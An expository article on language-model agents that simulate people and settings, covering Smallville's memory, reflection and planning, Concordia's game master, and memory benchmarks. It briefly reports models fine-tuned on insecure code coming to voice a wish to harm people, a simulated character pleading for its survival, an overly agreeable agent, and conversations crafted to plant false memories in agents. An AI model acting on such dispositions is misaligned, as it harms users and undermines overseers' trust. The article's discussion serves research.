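# Simulating People and Environments with Language Model Agents

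## What it means for a language model to simulate a person or a place

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) by assigning a probability to every possible token. To continue the text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. If the text describes a person and breaks off as that person is about to speak, the continuation will be something such a person might say. Researchers use this property to simulate survey respondents, customers, players in economic games and whole towns of people, as well as the settings in which those people act.

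The underlying model is the language model that produces the text. The persona is the description of the person the model is told to play. A generative agent is a language model combined with a memory and a planning procedure so that it acts as one character over time.

### From continuing a text to playing a character

Formally, a language model is a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, called the context. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two additions that turn this into a conversation partner: a turn-taking program that interleaves the user's text with the model's, and a prompt, usually hidden from the user, that contains a preamble in the style of a play script and some sample dialogue. The model continues text as its training data would, so the most likely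 continuation is a reply from someone who fits the preamble and talks like the sample. Every later line also joins the context, so a user can lead the character, on purpose or by accident, far from the part its designers wrote.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy experiment to illustrate how next-word prediction can yield one coherent person and not a blend of everybody who ever wrote. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. The articles the network then produced contradicted one another, but 31% were individually consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author,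 and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The network therefore had to infer who was writing an article to predict the rest of it. Andreas makes a weaker version of this claim for real models. He argues that they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of what an author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence the text that follows. He cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether the rating was favourable with 92% accuracy.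 Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

The word "partial" matters because a model's text can contradict itself. Andreas also quotes a passage from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child. Newer models rarely make such obvious mistakes, but the example shows the kind of failure to look for, in which the sentences are fluent but no single person with consistent beliefs would write them all.

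### The loop that makes an agent

A character that only talks needs only a context, but one that acts also needs an environment that responds to its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard formulation. At each step the environment has a state s, the facts that hold at that moment, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent receives an observation o, usually only part of the state, and adds it to its history h of earlier observations and actions. It then selects an action a, which changes the state, and the environment returns a new observation.

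In this loop, the agent follows a policy, π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of each action a given the history h and a goal g. The environment follows a transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the agent's action a, plus a rule for what the agent observes. Both the policy and the transition rule are conditional predictions. Zhu observes that ordinary text offers training material for both, since people write about what someone did in a situation and what happened next.

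A language model can simulate either the person or the place. In the second role, it is called a game master when it decides what happens in a simulated setting after the characters act, and a language world model when it predicts what a real environment would return. Ordinary software often simulates the place instead. In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a game engine moved the 25 generative agents who lived in the town of Smallville around a map.

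In a made-up scene, a generative agent named Ines walks into her kitchen and receives the observation that the stove is burning and her flatmate Paul is at the table with his back to it, wearing headphones. A sensible action depends on three inferences.

- About herself: her memory includes putting a pan of oil on the heat ten minutes ago, and her persona describes someone conscientious who has a train to catch. The fire is her doing, and she is the kind of person who would miss the train to deal with it.
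- About Paul: he can neither see the stove nor hear her, so he does not know about the fire. Shouting will not help. A hand on his shoulder will.
- About the world: turning off the gas removes the heat but leaves the oil alight, a lid will smother the flames, and water will make them leap.

Any of these inferences can be wrong while the others are right. If Ines warns Paul about flames he has been watching, she has understood the fire but misjudged what Paul knows. If she mistakenly throws water on the fire, the environment has to supply the consequence, and a language model simulating the environment may write that the fire goes out. Her mistake then enters her history as a success, and every later prediction builds on it. In a milder case from Park and colleagues' simulated town, a user changed the status of a character's stove to "burning", and the character turned it off and made her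 breakfast again.

### Where the idea came from

Social scientists ran loops of this kind long before language models existed. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent-based model as having agents with attributes and ways of deciding, an environment that constrains them, and interactions among agents and between agents and the environment. The modeller writes the rules by hand and watches what the group does. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, agents from two groups move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and a mixed city becomes segregated.

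Such a result shows that a rule is enough to produce a pattern, but not that the rule produced it in any real city. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this point about agent-based models in general, noting that several individual mechanisms can explain the same group pattern. Schelling's critics could point to structural racism and to lenders who refused to serve certain districts, neither of which appears in his model. Larooij and Törnberg write that the method stalled from about 2010. Modellers had often chosen their rules by intuition, other researchers could seldom replicate the models, and some findings turned out to result from software bugs.

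Game designers worked on the same problem, but they wanted believable characters, with the "illusion of life" that animators give a cartoon figure, and did not check whether the characters matched real people. Park and colleagues describe the techniques they used. Finite-state machines and behaviour trees, still the most common approach, switch a character between scripted behaviours. Cognitive architectures such as SOAR added short-term and long-term memory and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, and developers used them for simulated pilots in air-combat training. These characters could do only what developers had written for them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, removed the need for a script and produced superhuman StarCraft players. But ordinary life in a small town has no score that could serve as the reward.

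Language models removed the need for both script and score. No designer has to write a rule for burning stoves, because the training text already contains many accounts of what people do about fires. But Larooij and Törnberg stress that the resulting behavior is harder to explain. Unlike Schelling's rule, which anyone can read and argue with, billions of network parameters can't be read to find out why Ines reached for the water, and she may reach for the lid in a second run.

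### Simulators and the characters they run

If one network can produce Ines, Paul and the kitchen fire, it is odd to identify the network with any of them. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this observation into a theory by comparing the model to a law of physics. The same law governs how a scene unfolds whether it contains a goal-seeking animal or only rocks, and the law itself pursues no goal. On this account, the trained model is the law, or simulator, and whatever appears in the text is a simulacrum. A model that writes a villain's plans is not trying to make them succeed, and will just as readily write the villain's downfall.

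Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar position through the idea of role-play, but they argue that a chatbot, unlike an actor who has studied a part, does not commit to a single character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then plays twenty questions with it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because every object consistent with its earlier answers was still possible. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a range of characters also remains possible, and that this range narrows as the conversation goes on.

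A short persona fits many possible people, so two runs may simulate different ones. Shanahan and colleagues mention a remedy for this kind of inconsistency in a game of twenty questions, where the chatbot records its chosen object in a hidden note. A generative agent's memory does much the same for a character's past.

Both accounts describe a model trained only to predict text. Most models in use now have been trained further to be helpful assistants, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to blur in these models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think the distinction largely holds. In their view, later training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many the model can already play. As evidence, they cite the finding that models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests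 also begin to express a wish to harm people. This is what we would expect if training selects the sort of character who would sabotage code. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no sign of malice, and the models do not show the wider change.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether such a network has any agency beyond its characters. Anthropic adds in its announcement of the *persona selection model* that longer and more intensive later training may make future systems less like personas. An assistant model asked to play Ines must suppress a strong default character, the Assistant, and does not always succeed. Park and colleagues suspected that assistant training was why their townspeople spoke to one another so formally.

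### Whether playing a mind involves having one

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) frames the dispute over simulated minds by contrasting a simulated storm, which produces no rain, with a computer that multiplies, which really does calculate. Much of the dispute depends on which of the two a simulated mind resembles.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a character pleads for its survival, there is "no-one at home", only a model continuing text in which people plead for their lives. Jonathan Birch gives a more specific reason for this view, which Keeling and Street (2026) describe and oppose in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Successive replies in one conversation may come from different copies of a model in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Only the written record persists from one reply to the next, and Birch holds that this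 is the wrong kind of continuity for a mind.

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character exists. They place it in the exchange between user and model, where it can persist whichever machine computes the next line. Their argument relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider travels across the board. Someone who tracks the glider can predict the grid with far less computation than someone who computes each cell. On Dennett's view, a character has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it gives efficient, accurate and robust predictions that no lower-level description can give. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents built from language models. Their stored plans and memories are sentences designed to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology,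 and many philosophical theories require little more. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers takes a middle position, attributing quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the thread of a conversation and not to the model.

Birch's point about data centres seems the weaker part of his case, since two running copies of one model behave alike in a way that two people sharing a file do not. But the reply depends on Dennett being right, which Keeling and Street do not claim to have shown, and they do not discuss consciousness. They also grant that the characters in a game of Dungeons and Dragons have no minds of their own, because the minds of the two players explain the game better. A reader who thinks the underlying model explains the conversation better can likewise say that Ines has no mind of her own. Researchers can check whether a simulated person answers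 as the real one did without settling any of this. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that their descriptions of what agents do are shorthand and imply no genuine agency, and the same shorthand can be used for Ines.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

*Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a simulation as successful when an observer sees a likeness of the original in it. By that definition, the same simulation can succeed for a game player and fail for an economist, so it means little to call simulated people reliable without naming a standard.

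Believability is how convincing a character's behaviour seems to human judges. Individual accuracy is how often the simulation of a named person gives the same answer that person gave. Population fidelity is how closely a set of simulated answers matches the averages, spread and correlations of a real group's answers. Getting the causes right means an outcome arises in the simulation for the same reason it arises among people, so an intervention would change both in the same way.

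Success by one standard is poor evidence of success by another. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, report a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human 73% of the time. They also report that language models playing economic games give much more uniform answers than people do. These findings come from separate studies, but they are consistent. A model that tends to give the most expected reply will sound natural in any one conversation, but a thousand such replies will lack the eccentric and stubborn answers that some people give. Population fidelity is also poor evidence that each person is simulated accurately. If 60 of 100 real people say yes and 60 of their simulated counterparts do too, the totals agree even when many of the simulated people who say yes represent real people who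 said no.

Causes are the hardest to check, and language models make this harder than it was for Schelling. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models were trained on the social science literature, so a pattern that looks emergent may be a copy of a published finding. If a simulated town sorts itself into separate quarters, this could be the combined effect of neighbours' choices, or the model could be reproducing Schelling's result from its training data.

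## How a generative agent remembers, reflects and plans

A language model can answer a question in character from a one-paragraph persona, but the persona doesn't include what the character has already done that day. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus Mueller, a student in Smallville. When the model chooses his next action from only his background and the time of day, he eats lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one o'clock, which is absurd as a sequence even though each choice is sensible for that hour.

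A generative agent runs on an unmodified language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and a program controls what goes into the model's prompt. The program keeps a list of everything the agent has experienced and selects the entries relevant to the present moment. From time to time it has the model draw conclusions from those entries, and each day it has the model write a plan. It stores the conclusions and plans in the same list, as plain sentences, so the agent can retrieve them like any other memory.

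### The memory stream and the retrieval score

The memory stream is a list of entries, each holding a sentence, the time it entered the stream and the time the program last retrieved it. The first entries come from the character's persona. For John Lin, who works at Smallville's pharmacy, Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph of statements about his job, family and neighbours. The program split it at the semicolons, so John's opinion that Sam Moore is a kind man became a separate memory. After that, the game server adds an entry for whatever happens within the character's visual range. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, accumulates entries about setting out pastries, a customer studying for a chemistry test and an empty refrigerator.

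Most of these entries are irrelevant at any given moment. The full stream did not fit into the model's context, and Park and colleagues note that it can also distract the model. Summarising everything worked poorly too. When the model had a summary of all Isabella's experiences and she was asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and the cleanliness of the cafe. She talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party when the model had a selection of relevant memories instead.

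To make the selection, the program scores every memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency is 0.995 to the power h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved it. Each retrieval resets h to zero, so memories that are retrieved regularly keep a high recency.

When a memory enters the stream, the model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

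A memory's relevance depends on the situation, which the program describes in a short query. The program converts the query and each memory into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding u and the query's embedding v, u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

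Since these quantities have different ranges, the program rescales each one across all the memories using (x − min) / (max − min), so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each quantity can have its own weight, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

In a made-up example, Ines is in a supermarket deciding what to cook for her flatmate Paul, and her memory stream holds three memories. Each cell below gives the raw value, then the scaled one.

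| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul told Ines that peanuts make him ill | 200 | 0.367 → 0.00 | 8 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Ines's sister broke off her engagement | 48 | 0.786 → 0.67 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.67 |
| Ines put on her coat | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 1.10 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the program includes the one about peanuts. Without the relevance term, that memory would rank last, and the program would include the one about Ines's sister's engagement instead. In practice, the program includes as many of the top-ranked memories as fit.

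At a decay factor of 0.995 per game hour, recency takes about 138 game hours, nearly six days, to fall by half. Over a two-day simulation, it falls only to about 0.79. But rescaling spreads this narrow range from 0 to 1, so the memory that has gone longest without retrieval still scores a full point lower on recency than the newest one. A decay factor of 0.999 would have produced almost the same scaled scores.

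### Reflection

Retrieval can only return what is already in the memory stream, and a record of events can mislead. Park and colleagues asked Klaus which of the people he knew he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour, because they had interacted most often, although they only ever met in passing. To give a better answer, Klaus needed to draw a conclusion from several memories together.

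The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total exceeds 150. That takes 76 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

At the start of a round of reflection, the model receives the 100 latest records and proposes the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about or what his relationship is with Maria Lopez, another student. The program uses each question as a retrieval query, which can return earlier reflections as well as observations. The model receives the results as a numbered list and writes five insights, citing the statements that support each one. In one case, it concluded from four statements that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers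 to its evidence.

Reflections can cite other reflections as well as observations, so together they form a tree. The leaves are observations, such as Klaus reading a book on gentrification or talking to a librarian about his project, and the statements become more general towards the root. Once Klaus had reflections about his own passion for research and Maria's effort in hers, he chose Maria over Wolfgang.

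Reflection also helped Maria when the interviewers asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. She suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, whereas without reflection she said she did not know what he liked, despite their many conversations.

The agent adds each reflection to its memory stream and treats it the same way as a record of an actual event. If the model infers too much from a few encounters, the agent can later retrieve the mistaken conclusion and base further conclusions on it. A researcher can use the pointers to trace a belief back to its origin, but no step in the procedure checks whether the evidence justifies the belief. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language models in social simulation, warns that repeatedly selecting, summarising and reinterpreting memories can make a coherent identity harder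 to maintain.

### Planning, and when to abandon the plan

Planning prevents Klaus from eating a second and third lunch. Each entry in a plan gives a place, a starting time and a duration. For instance, one entry has Klaus reading and taking notes for his paper at his desk for 180 minutes from 9 am.

The model writes the plan from the top down. For Eddy Lin, John's nineteen-year-old son, the prompt gave his traits, his studies in music, his wish to spend more time on a new composition, and an outline of what he had done the day before, and ended at the first item of that day's plan. The model continued the plan in broad chunks, of which there are usually five to eight, including classes from 10 am, composing from 1 to 5 pm and bed by 11. The program then has the model divide the chunks into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's four o'clock break now consists of a snack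 at 4:00, a short walk around his workspace at 4:05 and some tidying up at 4:50.

These plans can change. At each time step, the agent's new observations go into the memory stream, and the model decides whether the character should carry on or react. For example, a painter who notices her easel has no reason to stop painting. But when John came home early and saw Eddy walking in the garden, the program searched John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy was doing. It condensed the results into a few lines, including that Eddy liked to walk there while thinking about music. The model proposed that John ask Eddy about his composition. The program then replanned John's day from that moment and generated the conversation line by line, using each speaker's memories of the other.

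Each action also needs a location. The program represents the town as a tree, with rooms inside buildings and objects inside rooms. Each agent has a copy of the tree that covers only the places it knows, and a place's entry can go out of date once the agent leaves. To decide where Eddy would walk, the language model chose the family house from the places he knew, then the garden from the parts of the house. Ordinary path-finding software moved him there. The model also decided how actions changed objects. When Isabella makes an espresso, for example, the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

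### What the Smallville evaluation measured

Park and colleagues ran their 25 agents for two game days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Afterwards they interviewed the agents with 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections.

Each question received five answers: one from the full architecture, three from versions without access to some or all of the memory stream, and one from a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life, inspected its memories and answered in its voice. Each of 100 judges watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the answers to one question from each category by how believable they were. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system related to the one used to rate chess players.

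| Source of the answer | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Park and colleagues report that the top and bottom ratings were eight standard deviations apart. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, and it shrinks as more judges submit rankings. The figure is therefore good evidence that the order is right, but much weaker evidence about the size of the improvement.

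The comparison also has limits. All four versions answered from memories that the full architecture had built up, and Park and colleagues withheld reflections or plans only at the interview, because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. They argue that this probably understates the value of the modules, since an agent without them would have behaved differently throughout the simulation. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not show how a town without reflection or planning would behave. Some questions also favoured memory by design, since an agent without its memory stream can't describe an acquaintance. In that condition Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing Rajiv Patel. The human baseline was a modest one, meant as a check on basic competence, and Park and colleagues had to replace four of the 25 sets of crowdworker answers because they were poor.

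Agents with the full architecture still made mistakes about their own pasts. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the local election closely, although he had heard that Sam Moore was running. Tom Moreno, John's colleague, knew that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was not sure there was a party, because retrieval had returned one memory and missed the other. Other agents embellished. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed an announcement. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. This error came from information in the underlying model about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

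To study the town's behavior as a group, Park and colleagues tracked two pieces of news that only one agent each knew at the start. After two days, eight of the 25 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen knew about Isabella's party. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had learned the news. They also asked the agents whether they knew of one another, and six of the 453 answers were hallucinations. The network's density, the share of possible pairs who knew of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 pairs.

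A user had given Isabella the idea of a party and Maria a crush on Klaus. On their own, the agents spread the word, and Maria helped decorate the cafe and invited Klaus to come with her. Five of the twelve agents with invitations came to the party. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. This was a single two-day run, so we can't tell from it how often such a party would succeed.

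Some odd behaviour increased as the agents gained experience. Agents who learned about a nearby bar started having lunch there, although the designers had intended it for evenings. Others walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people, or entered shops after closing time. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event or a Shakespeare reading, and by the end she claimed a strong interest in literature. Park and colleagues attribute this agreeableness to the model's training as an assistant.

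All of these results concern believability, using a 2023 model. The townspeople were invented, so their behaviour could not be compared with that of real counterparts. The interviews also give little evidence of whether a character changes over time as people do. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested this with 300 invented employees over six simulated workdays. They gave 36 language models the same daily stories and asked them to rate each employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety within it. Established psychological relations, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged, appeared in the right direction 84.3% of the time on average. Most of the 34 models with complete results also divided the variation correctly between differences among people and changes within one person. But the models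 generally failed to reproduce the correlations within a person and the spread of human ratings, and bigger models were no better at this overall. The benchmark did not vary the memory design, so it does not show whether retrieval or reflection would help.

### Concordia and its game master

Park and colleagues built one architecture for one town. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building other agents and settings. It uses the same kind of memory as Smallville but lets researchers choose what happens between remembering and acting.

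The choice consists of components. A component maintains a short statement about one aspect of the character, such as its plan, its finances or its mood. It may do so by retrieving memories and having the language model summarise them, or by running ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, can count the calories a character has eaten and check how long ago the last meal was. Together, these statements form the agent's working memory, z. With m for the long-term memory, Vezhnevets and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as two draws from the language model p:

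- action: aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ))
- update of component i: zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))

Each function f arranges its inputs into a prompt. Long-term memory affects the character's action only through the components, so any memory they leave out has no influence.

Vezhnevets and colleagues base a simple set of components on the work of the social scientists March and Olsen, who held that people generally act as if they were answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? An agent with these components does what seems fitting for someone like itself, rather than calculating which action would benefit it most. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect language models to be reasonably good at judging what is fitting because they learned from so much human culture. In one example in the library, agents with only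 these three components play four friends stuck in a snowed-in pub, two of whom are in a dispute over a crashed car. Another example has reflection, plan and identity components modelled on Smallville's agents, though Vezhnevets and colleagues caution that it is not an exact copy.

The game master, a role taken from tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons, controls the setting. Characters only say what they are attempting. The game master has its own memory and components, which describe the state of the world. It uses these and the attempted action aₜ to generate an event statement, eₜ ~ p(· | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ), which determines what actually happened. It then updates its components and sends an observation of the event to each character it judges to have noticed.

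In the original library, each turn begins with the game master updating its components and telling a character what it can currently perceive. A location component, for instance, gives the character only its own location. The character replies with an attempted action, and the game master writes the event statement and updates whatever the event has changed. Characters act in random order within each round. Researchers can also process their turns in parallel, which is much faster but, as Vezhnevets and colleagues warn, often leads to inconsistencies.

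A game master that only wrote prose could let a character spend the same coin twice. Concordia therefore uses ordinary code to track grounded variables, which are quantities such as money, possessions or votes that the experimenter chooses in advance. If a character tries to pay more than it has, the game master can reject the action and tell the character why. When one part of a setting needs more detail, another game master can temporarily take over. In a fishing village, the main clock might advance an hour at a time while a second game master simulates a fishing trip in shorter time steps.

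The component design also makes mistakes easier to locate, since the program can save the text of every component along with every action. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that an auditor ask whether an action was reasonable given the working memory at that moment. If it wasn't, the error came from the language model, and if it was, the error came from the components, which gave the model wrong or incomplete information. This test would have separated Tom's confusion about the party, a failure of retrieval, from Yuriko's mistake about Adam Smith, where the model added something that wasn't in her memory. It doesn't explain why the model produced a bad answer from a good prompt.

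The library's 2025 redesign, described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), made the game master the same type of entity as the characters. An entity is a name with a collection of components, and it can also represent a company or a court. Any number of components can supply context, but exactly one chooses the action, so a researcher can change how a character decides without changing the rest of it. Separate engines determine the order of events, with simultaneous moves for traders in a market, turns for a conversation, and free timing for social media. The paper also distinguishes between users who want a fair test of AI systems, a good story, or a model of real social processes. These aims can conflict, since a game master that bends the rules to improve the plot helps a storyteller but harms a social scientist's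 work.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, that version also made clocks optional and added ready-made sets of components and a way to save a simulation partway through. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web interface that requires no programming. The interface runs on version 2.4.0 with two small patches to the game master. Researchers have also used the library to stage psychology experiments. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), the game master runs a sequence of scenes, each with a fixed location, cast and set of events. The characters, which run on Google's Gemma 2 model, can say anything but can't depart from the laboratory procedure.

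### Whether current models still need the modules

Smallville's agents needed retrieval partly because their memories did not all fit into a prompt. Many current models accept prompts that could hold every memory from the two-day simulation, but irrelevant memories might still distract the model.

Recent tests suggest that a long context is not a full substitute for a memory system. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing an active memory agent with one that relied only on a long context cut the completion rate from over 80% to roughly 45% on MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks that span several sessions. *Learning to Remember* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maintain an organised memory as new material came in. The agent scored 13.3 points lower on average without that upkeep, when it only retrieved material at the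 time of a question. Doubling the context available for each session from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens helped only modestly.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested selection more directly, using τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One model maintained a bank of memories and decided at each step whether to remind the acting agent of something. Showing the acting agent the entire bank at every step worked better than having no memory system, but scored 2.6 to 2.8 points lower than selective reminders, depending on the method of averaging. So selection helped, but most of the benefit here may come from keeping good notes.

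How the program selects memories also affects whether it finds the right one. Smallville's relevance score compares the wording of a memory and a query but ignores the circumstances in which the memory arose. *RaMem* (2026) tested a system that considers those circumstances, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The right memory was among the top ten results for 72% of questions. That share fell to 44% without the ranking by context and to 42% without information about the session a memory came from.

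The case for reflection is less clear, partly because the word now covers several techniques. *RecMem* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Removing the summaries of past episodes, perhaps the closest counterpart to Smallville's reflections, lowered the score only from 81.1 to 79.9. Removing a separate store of extracted facts lowered it to 70.6, and removing the "subconscious memory", a further layer that the system searches directly, lowered it to 51.9. But recalling what someone said requires details, whereas Klaus had to judge whose company he would enjoy. Summaries could be essential for that kind of judgment even if they add almost nothing to recall.

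In *ARC* (2026), reflection is closer to editing. When a long web search stalls, the model revises its notes and checklist. The complete system beat every reduced version, especially on the harder benchmarks. *ARC* suggests that reflection works better on condensed notes than on the raw history. Smallville's reflection starts from the 100 latest raw records, so that part of its design may be worth reconsidering.

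Tests like these have correct answers, which makes them easier to score than a townsperson's behaviour. Developers of simulated people still use the modules. In *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026) adapted the modules to simulate people fleeing a fire. Their agents perceive, remember, reflect on how urgent the situation is, plan and act. The language model decides whether to leave and which street to take, and a conventional search algorithm handles the next few steps. In one validation, which the researchers call minimal, two agents walked home past a stationary fire. The risk-averse agent kept to the edge of the map, and the risk-prone one passed closer to the flames. This is evidence that the persona influences the route, but the test doesn't show how much memory or reflection contributed.

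In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) removed memory from a simulated society much simpler than Smallville. Five agents, running on small models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions. They earned more for harder questions and nothing for wrong answers. They used energy for every token they generated and shut down when they ran out. Each agent's prompt normally contained a plain log of its own last ten rounds and the last five rounds of every other agent, with no retrieval score or reflection.

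Without these logs, the agents took many more risks. The share of hard questions rose from 38.1% to 56.6% when each agent sought energy for itself, and from 36.1% to 58.3% when they sought it for the group. Hansen and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents adjust their risks to past results, but it isn't clear that the added caution benefited them. In both conditions, four of the five agents gained more energy per unit used without memory than with it, although the results varied widely across only five runs.

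## How an agent models itself

Ines, the made-up character with the burning pan, will say yes if asked whether she would miss a train to put out a fire. Her answer might come from a line in her prompt that describes her as conscientious, from the underlying model's prediction of what it would write in such a scene, or from a state inside the network that shapes the network's output about itself. "Self-model" can mean any of these, so it helps to give each its own name.

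A character's self-description is the text it keeps about who it is, which a researcher can check against the record of what the character did. Self-prediction is the underlying model's ability to forecast its own outputs. To test it, a researcher runs the model in the situation it made a forecast about, then compares the accuracy of its forecast with that of an outsider who has seen the same past behaviour. Introspective access is a causal link between a state inside the network and the network's report of that state. To show this link, an experimenter has to know the state without asking the model, usually by having put it there.

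### The paragraph an agent keeps about itself

Park and colleagues assemble a Smallville agent's self-description from three searches of its memory stream. For Eddy Lin, the music student, the program searches for his core characteristics, his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life. The language model summarises what each search returns, and the program joins the three summaries to Eddy's name, age and fixed traits. It rebuilds the self-description at regular intervals.

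This paragraph is included in the prompts that plan Eddy's day, decide whether he reacts to what he sees, choose where he walks and write his half of a conversation, so it helps produce the behaviour it describes. Park and colleagues expected the paragraph to change as later memories outnumbered those taken from the persona.

The interview with Klaus Mueller shows how such an account can change within a single interview. Asked about his interests, Klaus named his research on gentrification and his passion for exploring different perspectives. Asked later what inspired him most, he mentioned the intersection of local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. These are unusual interests for a sociology student and, like Isabella's interest in literature, they seem to come from neighbours.

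The design also allows a mistaken conclusion to sustain itself. Suppose Ines left the stove only because Paul called her to the door, but after the fire the model stores the reflection that she is careless in the kitchen. When the program next searches for her core characteristics, that reflection will probably match the query better than the record of Paul's call, because it already names a characteristic. The model then describes her as careless in her summary and plans her week from it, so she buys ready meals, and no record of a well-cooked dinner enters the memory stream to correct the conclusion. Each retrieval also renews the conclusion's recency score. In the next round of reflection, the model can cite both the carelessness and the ready meals as evidence that Ines doesn't look after herself.

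This chain is an inference from how the program works, and Park and colleagues did not measure how often it happens. They do warn of a deliberate version, in which someone crafts a conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened.

### Identity drift

In Smallville, an agent's self-description changes as a by-product of retrieval. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure such changes. Each of its 25 characters has a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The program locks one copy of the profile and lets the character edit a second copy whenever it reflects. Identity drift is the difference between the two copies.

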